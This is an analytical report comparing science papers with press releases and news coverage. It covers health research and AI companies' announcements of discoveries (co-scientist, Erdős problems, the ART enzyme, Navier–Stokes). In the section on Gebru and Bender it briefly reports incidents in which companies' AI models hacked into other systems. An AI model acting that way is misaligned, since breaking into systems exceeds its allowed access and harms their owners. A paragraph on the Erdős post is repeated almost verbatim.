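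The Cardiff method does not count a press release as exaggerated if it copies an overstatement from the journal article. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) also checked the article for spin. It covered 70 releases about randomised trials from EurekAlert! and examined the conclusion of each abstract, the release and the longest news story about the trial.

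Of the 41 trials with news coverage, 17 had spin in the abstract, and in 16 of those the same spin reappeared in both the press release and the news. The other 24 trials had no spin in the abstract, but three of their press releases added it, and the news repeated it each time.

The pattern was similar across all 70 trials, including those without news coverage. Of the 28 releases about an abstract with spin, 26 also contained spin, compared with 7 of the other 42. Whether a press officer had written the release made almost no difference. The coders agreed only moderately on what counted as spin, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the difference is too large to depend on a few disputed cases.

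Yavchitz and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a release changed how readers judged the treatment. Pairs of assessors read either the full article or only the release, and judged whether patients should get the treatment. They considered it beneficial in 38 of the 70 trials based on the articles, and in 55 based on the releases. The release made the treatment look better than the article did in 19 trials, and worse in three.

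For these trials, most of the overstatement in the news was already in the abstract. The Cardiff figures don't contradict this, since they measure only overstatement added later. Trials may also leave press officers less to add. The most common exaggeration in releases about observational studies is a causal claim, which a randomised trial can support.

### Which results held up

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to 534 releases from eight leading journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with 348 releases from the same 20 universities in the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and two people coded every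 set.

The table gives the odds ratio between exaggeration in the release and in the news, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of statement | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.5) |
| Cause from correlation | 20 (7.6 to 51) | 11 (3.9 to 30) | 24 (9.0 to 62) |
| Animals to humans | 56 (15 to 211) | Too few cases | 27 (6.1 to 116) |

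The result for causal claims held up best in the replication. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 82% of news stories did too, compared with 16% when the release was faithful to the paper. These figures are almost the same as in the original study.

The replication did not reproduce the result for advice. News stories exaggerated advice less often after an exaggerated release (49%) than after a faithful one (60%), a difference that could be chance. Bratton and colleagues attribute this to how exaggerated advice was defined. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of some disease, a responsible reporter may add that readers should not eat too much of it, but the coders had to record this as exaggerated advice if the paper never said so. They also had to record exaggeration when a press officer turned guidance for doctors into guidance for patients.

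News stories still repeated press releases that exaggerated what animal studies showed about humans, but the share of releases that did this fell from 36% to 21%. By then, many of the universities had signed an agreement to be open about animal research, including in media releases. Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff team that some earlier releases had left out the animals to avoid drawing attention to the laboratories that kept them. So the first study probably counted some of these deliberate omissions as exaggeration.

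Journal press releases exaggerated less often than university ones. About 23% of the journal releases exaggerated advice and 21% exaggerated causal claims. Scientists usually have less say in a journal's release than in their university's, so the difference is some evidence against the idea that scientists restrain press officers. Sumner and colleagues suggest that universities exaggerate more because they compete harder for attention, while newsrooms already schedule regular coverage of the leading journals.

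A team outside Cardiff used software and found a similar difference. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to classify claims as causal, conditionally causal or correlational, then applied the models to 16,431 pairs of releases and observational health papers from 2008 to 2020. In 22% of the pairs, the release presented a correlation as causal. Universities did this 1.5 times as often as journals, and the overall rate fell slightly over the period. The software compared the opening of the release only with the conclusion of the abstract, so it would have missed a causal claim elsewhere in the paper.

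The measured rate of exaggeration also depends on the scale used to rank the strength of claims. Readers don't consistently treat "might cause" as a stronger claim than "is associated with". *Causal claims about correlations reduced in press releases following academic study* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts only claims that one thing causes or can cause another. On a similar scale, the rate for the 2011 university releases drops from 33% to 19%.

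With the new scale, Bratton and colleagues found that 28% of releases exaggerated a causal claim in early 2014 and 13% did in early 2015, just after the first Cardiff paper appeared. The paper may have made press officers more careful, but the rate had earlier risen from 19% to 28%, so these changes may also be random variation. The individual estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 16 to 45% for 2014. A range of roughly one release in eight to one in three is safer than any single figure.

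### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The obvious reason to exaggerate is to get into the news. To test whether this works, all three Cardiff studies compared the shares of faithful and exaggerated releases that led to at least one story. Each cell gives the figure for faithful releases first, then the figure for exaggerated ones.

| Type of statement | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
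|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 52%, 59% | 53%, 34% | 45%, 57% |
| Cause from correlation | 50%, 57% | 49%, 66% | 56%, 57% |
| Animals to humans | 43%, 50% | Too few cases | 35%, 44% |

None of the differences in coverage that favour exaggerated releases is statistically significant. The only clear difference is that journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage. The Cardiff researchers therefore report no evidence that exaggeration helps releases get coverage.

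These results don't rule out a benefit from exaggeration. Exaggerated releases did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though sometimes by very little. One release can appear in more than one row, so the comparisons overlap and seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks. But the intervals for the first study include gains of more than 20 percentage points.

Bratton and colleagues report that a Dutch study of 129 releases, by Schat and colleagues, did find that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04. Their own conclusion that there "appears to be no benefit" to exaggerating goes a little further than the data, since a small benefit is still possible even though a large one looks unlikely.

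Observational comparisons have another weakness. Press officers may exaggerate most when a study is dull, which would hide a real benefit of exaggeration, or when it is exciting, which would suggest a benefit that doesn't exist. In an experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe, Bott and colleagues avoided this problem by giving trainee journalists sets of releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect which stories the trainees chose. Their most common reasons were the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Working editors may choose differently, but the trainees' answers are plausible.

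News coverage also seems to depend little on the strength of the evidence. The systematic review *Quality of information in news media reports* cites a finding that observational studies and small trials with proxy outcomes got as much coverage as large trials that measured outcomes that matter to patients.

### What happens to caveats

Because caveats are rare, Sumner and colleagues studied them by combining their university and journal data, which covered 996 releases. Only 14% of the relevant releases included a caveat for a causal claim, and 15% included one for explicit advice.

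Reporters did not avoid releases with caveats. Of the releases with a caveat about cause, 63% made the news, compared with 47% of those without. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher figure for causal claims is some evidence against the idea that caveats drive reporters away, but it doesn't show that caveats attract them, because press officers may add caveats mainly when they already expect coverage.

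News stories also often repeated the caveats in press releases. When a release had a caveat about cause, 46% of the stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 7.6, though the paper's abstract gives 9.5. For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%.

When a press release includes a caveat, news stories are much more likely to include one too, but more than half still leave it out. Aike Vonk, a doctoral researcher who compared press releases and news about plastic in the ocean, mainly noticed omissions. Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation* describes one of Vonk's cases, a release about a type of mealworm that could eat plastic. The Australian researchers said that much more work was needed before the mealworm could help clean up the oceans. The news stories left this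 out and gave the impression that someone had found a solution.

Sumner and colleagues found no association between caveats and exaggeration in press releases, so a release could state in its headline that coffee causes headaches and mention near the end that the study couldn't show this. They also note that reporters might ignore caveats more often if every release had them.

### Whether the release is the cause

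All these comparisons between releases and news are observational, so they can't establish that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. Matt Shipman, a press officer at North Carolina State University, told Hughes that a researcher who exaggerates in the release will probably exaggerate in interviews as well. The release would then be "a symptom of the problem", and correcting it might change little. Sumner and colleagues raise the possibility that some papers are easy to misread in the same way, so a reporter who never saw the release could make the same mistake as the press officer.

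There is good evidence that reporters copy press releases. Vonk found that they often reproduced most of a university's text, including its framing and the lead researcher's quotes, without asking other scientists. The newspapers in that study mentioned an urgent need to act on ocean plastic only when the release did. *UK media reporting of NICE recommendation of crizanlizumab* traces many of the spurious statements in British news about how well a sickle cell drug worked to press releases from NHS England, part of the country's health service.

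The European Science-Media Hub's *Why hype in press releases is ineffective and how to fix it* (2022) reports that stories were 2.5 times as likely to contain hyped findings when they had no quotes from independent experts. Reporters who depend on the release may be repeating its errors. Careless reporters could also be both not contacting independent experts and exaggerating on their own.

The change in animal research is more informative. Universities began to mention animals more often because of an agreement about openness, not because reporters had changed. Between the two university studies, the share of news stories that exaggerated what animal research showed about humans fell from 47% to 33%. If releases had no influence, there would be little reason for the news to improve when the releases did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers who had become more open in releases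 may also have become more open in interviews. Adams and colleagues have since tested the link more directly, in a randomised trial that altered the wording of real releases.

Even if press releases cause the exaggeration in news, scientists share the blame with press officers, because they help draft most university releases and approve them before they go out. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases had claimed more than they thought the science justified.

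### Using the paper as the standard

The coders compare each release with its paper, so they don't have to judge the science, which they could hardly do for hundreds of studies in different specialties. But they miss any exaggeration that is already in the paper.

In the 2014–15 data, Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the journal articles based on correlational evidence already made causal claims. They excluded these articles because their scale had no stronger claim for a release to make. Between 13 and 28% of the remaining releases added a causal claim. If the releases about the excluded articles repeated the articles' claims, then about half of all the releases claimed a cause, and most of those would not have counted as exaggerated because they matched the articles.

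Not all of those claims were wrong. Large observational studies can support a causal conclusion if other researchers have replicated them and they account for other explanations. Some papers are also too cautious, so a stronger release may be fair. Sumner and colleagues doubt that papers are often too cautious, because the pressure to publish leads researchers to claim as much as they can defend.

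The coding also doesn't cover most omissions. Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, searched 130 stories from Google News's health section for 18 kinds of spin, including failures to mention side effects that the scientific article had reported. They found at least one kind in 88% of the stories. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* compared 50 news reports with trials from 2023 and 2024 and found that 43 agreed with the trial's conclusions and the other seven overhyped the result. Only 14 of the 50 mentioned the study's limitations. The large difference between the two studies probably comes more from what they counted than from any improvement in the news, since a report can get the conclusion right and still leave out the side effects.

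### What an audit of AI releases would look for

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of press releases about AI research, with each claim coded in the paper, the release and the news. The nearest audit, *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023), covers advertising. It compared the marketing of 119 medical devices with summaries of the documents their makers had sent to the FDA. Fifteen devices (12.6%) were discrepant, meaning that their marketing mentioned AI that their clearance did not cover, and another eight were debatable. The comparison does not show whether companies exaggerated how well their AI worked.

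Other work covers only parts of the path from research paper to news story. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan analysed more than 50 news articles about AI and criticised reporters for repeating companies' statements, but did not compare the articles with research papers. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) draws on interviews about publicity for research on how people use computers, so it can show how distortions happen but not how often. In one case, a university's release mistakenly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder, and a reporter called to ask about it even after the university had corrected the error. Participants also described journalists who picked some statements from a release and ignored others.

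Of the three types of exaggeration in the Cardiff studies, applying animal results to humans has the closest equivalent in AI research. In both cases, researchers test something in one setting and the press release describes it as working in another. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) includes this in its definition of AI hype, under which a performance claim is supported only if the result holds outside the original experiment. The table gives three versions of this exaggeration, with invented examples.

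| Step | Result in the paper | Faithful release | Exaggerated release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data to clinic | A model found 90% of the tumours in 2,000 old scans | "AI finds most tumours in stored scans" | "AI finds most tumours in patients" |
| Benchmark to job | A model got 92% on a set of legal exam questions | "AI does well on legal exam questions" | "AI can do a lawyer's work" |
| Prediction to product | A model predicted that 50 new compounds would be stable | "Computer predicts 50 new compounds" | "AI discovers 50 materials for better batteries" |

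Coders could apply the scale used for animal research to AI-assisted research with almost no changes. A release would score lowest if it named the setting of the test, higher if it left the setting out, and highest if it claimed success in a clinic, on the job or in a product. Haneef and colleagues coded health stories for a similar problem and found that reporters had treated preliminary results as ready for use on patients in 12% of them.

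The step from results on stored data to claims about the clinic would probably be the easiest to code, because papers give the source of their data in the methods section, and it would also be common. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 252 of the 305 devices whose makers reported how they collected test data had been tested only on existing records. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. A press release that says a cleared device saves lives will therefore usually go beyond the published evidence, even if the claim is true.

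Coders would find it harder to judge releases that go from a benchmark result to a claim that a system can do a job, partly because the paper often makes that claim already. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system had reached human parity in machine translation. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticises this as a severe overstatement, given what most people would expect of a human-level translator. A release that repeated the claim would still have accurately reported the paper. Models also improve quickly, so coders would have to judge each claim by the evidence available on the day of the release.

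*The Dangers of Underclaiming* is mainly about the opposite error, researchers' unjustified claims about what language systems cannot do. A fair audit would count releases that understate the evidence as well as those that overstate it. The Cardiff studies counted only overstatements, whereas the blinded readers in Yavchitz and colleagues' study could overestimate or underestimate the findings.

Coders would judge the step from prediction to product by checking whether anyone had made the predicted item and tested it in use. A story that described DeepMind's 2.2 million predicted crystals as discoveries had moved the claim at least one step up the scale.

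Exaggerated causal claims have a partial equivalent in AI research. If a hospital installs an AI tool and deaths fall that year, a release that credits the tool treats a correlation as a cause, which is the mistake the Cardiff team coded. More often, an AI study measures accuracy and the release says the tool "improves diagnosis". Coders would need an extra rule for these cases, because the paper reports no correlation to compare with the claim.

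Advice has the weakest equivalent in AI-assisted research. A press release can urge hospitals to adopt a tool, as some papers do. The advice scale was also the one that failed to replicate, so it would be a poor measure to start with.

Some exaggerations about AI fit none of the three types. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) re-examines a study on reconstructing images from people's brain activity. The original paper put little emphasis on its "Bayesian" approach, which combines prior knowledge with new data. According to the reanalysis, later press releases emphasized it more, which may have made the method look newer than it was. An audit would need a separate code for novelty, and even that would have missed the A-Lab's 41 "novel" compounds, because the disputed word was already in the paper's title.

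Software could reduce the work such an audit requires. The Cardiff team's journal study took about 700 full days of work before the analysis began. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) presents a method for detecting exaggeration automatically and a test set drawn from experts' coding of health releases. The method would need new examples before anyone could trust it on AI releases, because a model trained to detect a change from "linked to" to "causes" may still miss a change from "stored scans" to "patients".

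Until someone does this work, the health figures are only a rough guide to AI. Reporters probably repeat university releases about AI much as they repeat those about health, since the same press offices write many of them and the pattern for causal claims held in every sample. The rates of exaggeration are less likely to apply to AI, because they differed between universities and journals, and from year to year, even within British health research. When a company announces a result only on its blog, coders have no paper to compare the announcement with.

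## How AI companies announce discoveries

A company that announces a discovery by its own AI is also advertising the AI. University press officers want coverage too, but a university doesn't sell the microscope its biologists used. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, for instance, describes giving the company's model Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's chemical tests. The model returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and gave a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. A chemist could check this modest claim and could also buy access to the model, which Anthropic describes as "generally available".

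An AI company can publish a claim and its own technical report on the same day, before anyone else has reviewed either. It often names the AI as the discoverer. Universities also have money at stake, because they patent inventions and start companies, but they usually time a press release to a peer-reviewed article, so anyone can compare the two.

Two similar announcements each followed a search through large collections of DNA for systems like CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted to edit genes. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* (2025) described a family called TIGR, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described one called ART.

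| | MIT, February 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named discoverer | Scientists | Claude |
| Accompanying paper | Article in the journal *Science* | Company's own report, without peer review |
| What the system does | Uses RNA to find chosen sites on DNA | Unknown |
| Promise in the headline | Simpler delivery of gene-editing therapies | A resemblance to CRISPR |

MIT's headline made a bolder claim about medicine, but the claim had better support because the researchers knew what their system did and could explain why its small size might help deliver a therapy.

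Anthropic had been more modest earlier in the year than the September headline, which credited Claude with the discovery. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (February 2026) reports the view of Anthropic's Jonah Cool that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, would take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the discoveries.

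### Truth, novelty, credit and importance

To call something a discovery is to claim that it is true, that nobody had found it before, that the named discoverer did the work, and that it matters. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

Claims about a finding's truth, novelty, credit and practical importance each need different evidence. An experiment or a proof can settle whether a finding is true. The usual test of novelty is a search of the literature, which misses whatever other laboratories know but haven't published. Credit depends on records of who did what, including prompts and logs that only the company may hold. Practical importance depends on what people do with the finding, which may take decades to become clear.

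### Google's AI co-scientist and the "superbug" hypothesis

On 19 February 2025 Google announced the AI co-scientist, a system of several agents built on its Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them and compare them in pairs, and the system refines the winners and repeats the process.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the AI system a question his team had already answered but not published. He asked how the same cf-PICIs, which are stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes, had got into several species of bacteria. They spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The team's experiments had shown that cf-PICIs take tails from a variety of phages. After two days, the system ranked that hypothesis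 first.

The BBC's headline was "AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years". The comparison is unfair to the scientists, because their years included the experiments and the AI's two days did not. The word "superbug" also suggests progress against drug-resistant infections. Understanding how DNA moves between bacteria may eventually help fight those infections, but nobody had tested a treatment.

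The hypothesis was correct, and holding back a known answer was a sensible way to test the system. The main objection was about novelty. *New Scientist* reported that the system's material included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which had established that cf-PICIs steal phage tails. At the time, the team thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages in the same cell, so one step was missing. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. This resembles mild data leakage, since the system had most but not all of the answer.

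Penadés was so surprised by the result that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not. In its announcement, Google called the system an "assistive technology" that drew on decades of open-access research, which is a fair description of what happened.

The experiments and an account of the AI test have since appeared in the journal *Cell*. Penadés also told the BBC that the system's other suggestions made sense, and that his group had started work on one they had never considered. That suggestion is more interesting evidence than the headline result, because nobody knew the answer in advance. But a few good suggestions on one question can't show how often the system's top-ranked hypothesis is wrong.

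### OpenAI staff and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. On that site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had located published papers that already solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. The word "found" contributed to the confusion because it can mean either working out a solution or locating an existing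 one.

Days earlier, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had described the same kind of work correctly. He wrote that the model was very good at searching the literature and had found a 20-year-old solution to a problem still listed as open. Later posts by OpenAI staff left out the literature search, and no press officer or reporter was responsible for the omission.

Weil deleted the post. Bubeck, who had also posted a misleading version, deleted his and apologised. He said that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature, but that this was still valuable. He had a point, because old papers often use different terms for the same idea, and even Bloom, who knows these problems better than almost anyone, had not known of the papers GPT-5 located.

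Weil's claim was false when he made it, but models have since solved Erdős problems that were still open, rather than just looking up existing solutions. Anthropic describes these problems as "falling at a rate of several a month", and Bloom helped write the mathematicians' paper confirming the unit distance disproof of May 2026. OpenAI had changed its procedure by then and asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it.

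### Anthropic's CRISPR-like pattern

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours on the search and picked out a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, surrounded by a repeating pattern. The company named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Anthropic introduced the result with three famous precedents: the enzymes that cut DNA at specific sequences; the heat-resistant enzyme used in PCR, a method for copying DNA; and CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. All three began as oddities, but so did many things in genomes that turned out to be of little use. A reader who sees only the successes will overestimate ART's chances of proving useful.

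#### What the evidence showed

The reverse transcriptase (RT) was already known. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) explains that Anthropic presented only the particular pattern around it as new. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares the announcement with the accompanying technical report, in which the researchers wrote that they "have not shown that the RT is active" and that its role in the phage is "currently unknown".

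In the short description of its post, Anthropic calls ART an enzyme system "whose function is still unknown", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of ART's "biotechnological utility (if any)". SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) excerpts an early news report that nonetheless described the enzymes as working "in a new way", which nobody had shown.

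The company was less careful about how much Claude had done. In the post, Anthropic wrote that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". According to the technical report, which lists six human authors, the search ran without human intervention, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". By the definition used in the press-release studies, the post was exaggerated. Amodei's phrase, "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", was more accurate.

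#### What specialists objected

Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who has worked on TIGR, read the report before publication and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Others thought Anthropic had announced it too early. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

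Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years but had not published. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages that carry them. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," Mestre told the *New York Times*, whose story also ran in *The Irish Times* as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers knew about such systems.

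Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing unpublished findings with it in the process. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* that Mestre decided to stop using Claude and recommended that others look for alternatives.

#### The reply, and what is known now

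Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Bot Mutiny found no conclusive evidence of who discovered ART first or how Claude came to flag it.

Scientists normally give priority to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic could reasonably describe an unpublished pattern as novel. It could also be reasonable for Mestre to object to the claim that a machine had discovered something already in the team's files. When Anthropic updated its post in late October, it still described ART's function as unknown.

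People disagree about the result's importance partly because they are judging two different achievements, the AI's research work and the biological finding. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advancement because the AI had done most of it alone, but noted that its use in biology was unclear. Cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few worth a biologist's time is an impressive demonstration of what agents can do. MIT Technology Review accepted this but objected to the company's insistence that the system had made a discovery. ART's importance to biologists depends on experiments that nobody has finished.

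### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. It concerns the equation for the motion of a fluid such as water:

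∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *t* is time, *p* is pressure, *ν* measures how thick and sticky the fluid is, and **f** is any outside force. A second equation, ∇ · **u** = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed. The term (**u** · ∇)**u** describes how a fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate fast movement in a small space. The term with *ν* describes how that movement spreads out again. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the concentration can ever outweigh the spreading enough for a smooth flow to reach infinite speed, which they call blowing up.

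OpenAI's proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has verified the proof.

Specialists objected on other grounds. According to *Media Monitor*, *Scientific American* asked whether this was the most important version of the problem. The Clay Institute's official wording allows a counterexample to include an outside force. But a carefully designed force can help push the flow towards blowing up, so it is more revealing to ask what a fluid does without one (**f** = 0).

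The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputed the credit. He had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. According to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), they had also relied heavily on AI, and a computer can check their proof too. So the question critics had called more important stayed open for only ten more weeks. It is still unclear how much OpenAI's proof owes to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

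Neither result has an obvious practical use. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing it at blow-up. Engineers can still use the equations for pipes and aircraft.

### What outsiders can check

| Case | Truth | Novelty | Credit | Practical importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist | Correct | Unpublished, but most of the pieces were in print | Penadés's team found it first | No treatment tested |
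| Erdős claim, October 2025 | False as worded | None | Belongs to the earlier papers | Useful for searching the literature |
| ART | The pattern exists; what it does is unknown | Unpublished, but other biologists say they knew of it | Disputed | Unknown |
| Navier–Stokes | Proved | New result; the method's origin is disputed | Disputed | None yet |

Evidence that a finding is not new can also be evidence that it is true. If Mestre's team had already noticed the repeats, Anthropic's agents were not the first to find them, but they had probably found something real. The AI co-scientist's hypothesis was similarly convincing because a laboratory had already confirmed it.

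Outsiders can usually check a mathematical claim much sooner than a biological one. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no effort, so a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that most recent AI-enabled discoveries have been in areas "where verification is relatively fast".

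It is harder for outsiders to check who deserves credit. Penadés, Mestre and Buckmaster all had reason to ask whether an AI company had benefited from their unpublished work, and each time the company denied it. The denials may well be true, but the companies hold the training data and logs that could confirm them. Universities rarely face this suspicion, because they don't run the software their rivals use to write code and draft papers.

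People also disagree about whether software can deserve credit for discoveries. In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from its newest models. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) quotes the remark and warns that experts may struggle to agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI. On one philosophical view, a discoverer must have capacities that AI systems lack, such as competence and awareness of its own thinking. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that an AI can be a discoverer without these capacities.

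A headline such as "Claude discovers" leaves out the people who chose the question, directed the analysis and did the laboratory work, even if the reported finding is correct.

### Gebru and Bender's argument

The day before Anthropic announced ART, MIT Technology Review published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry. They asked whether the public was watching a run of civilisation-changing breakthroughs or just marketing. Their examples included Anthropic's claim in April that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws, several incidents in which companies' models had hacked into other systems, and mathematical breakthroughs claimed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

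According to Gebru and Bender, specialists who examined these events found much less than the companies had advertised. The hacking incidents were mainly ordinary security failures, and the mathematical results were less new than they looked. Much of the press had repeated the companies' descriptions of their software as humanlike. Gebru and Bender argue that such language makes a product seem powerful, and that phrases such as "rogue model" shift the blame for its behaviour from the company to the product. This fits a broader argument by Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

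The proofs are the hardest evidence for Gebru and Bender to explain away. The unit distance disproof, the Jacobian counterexample and the Navier–Stokes solution are all correct, and they gave the first answers to questions that had been open for decades.

Gebru and Bender have a better case about methods. It is supported by Wood's complaint about missing citations in the unit distance paper and Buckmaster's statement that the approach to Navier–Stokes came from people. But mathematicians regularly solve old problems by combining known methods in a new way, and their colleagues call the results breakthroughs. By that standard, several of the summer's results are breakthroughs. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof, which came two months after the essay, makes it even harder to treat such announcements as only marketing.

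An announcement can report a real breakthrough and also be marketing, and the essay's criticism of the language applies even when the proof is sound. Someone who reads that a model made a discovery is less likely to ask who should have searched for earlier work, or who will correct the claim if it is wrong. In the ART case, only people at Anthropic could answer Mestre.

### The Fields medallists' complaint

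On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

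When people do the work, solving a mathematical problem has often been a good proxy for advancing mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem has almost no uses, but over three centuries, attempts to prove it gave mathematicians ideas they still use elsewhere. If a company's agents produce a correct proof that teaches nobody much, the company has met its benchmark, but mathematicians have lost a problem that might have led them to new ideas. Drug researchers have a similar difficulty with their own proxy measures.

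The medallists' complaint is almost the opposite of Gebru and Bender's. They object partly because the models succeed, so another correct proof would not reassure them. The evidence on understanding is mixed. Mathematicians quickly built on the unit distance disproof, but Bloom agreed only with reservations that it had taught them something about geometry.

The medallists owe their prestige largely to solving hard problems, which gives them a stake in the matter but doesn't make them wrong. Announcements usually give the problem's age, the number of agents and the hours they took, none of which measures understanding.

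### Predictions of cures

AI executives have also made predictions about medicine that go far beyond any particular result.

| Who and when | Prediction | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2024 essay | AI could compress biological progress expected "over the next 50-100 years into 5-10 years" | The clock starts only once much more powerful AI exists |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 21 January 2025, at the White House | "We will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate" | "As this technology progresses" |
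| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 20 April 2025, on CBS's *60 Minutes* | The end of disease is "within reach" | "Maybe within the next decade or so" |
| Sam Altman, 23 September 2025, blog post | With 10 gigawatts of computing power, "AI can figure out how to cure cancer" | "Maybe", and only if AI keeps improving as OpenAI expects |

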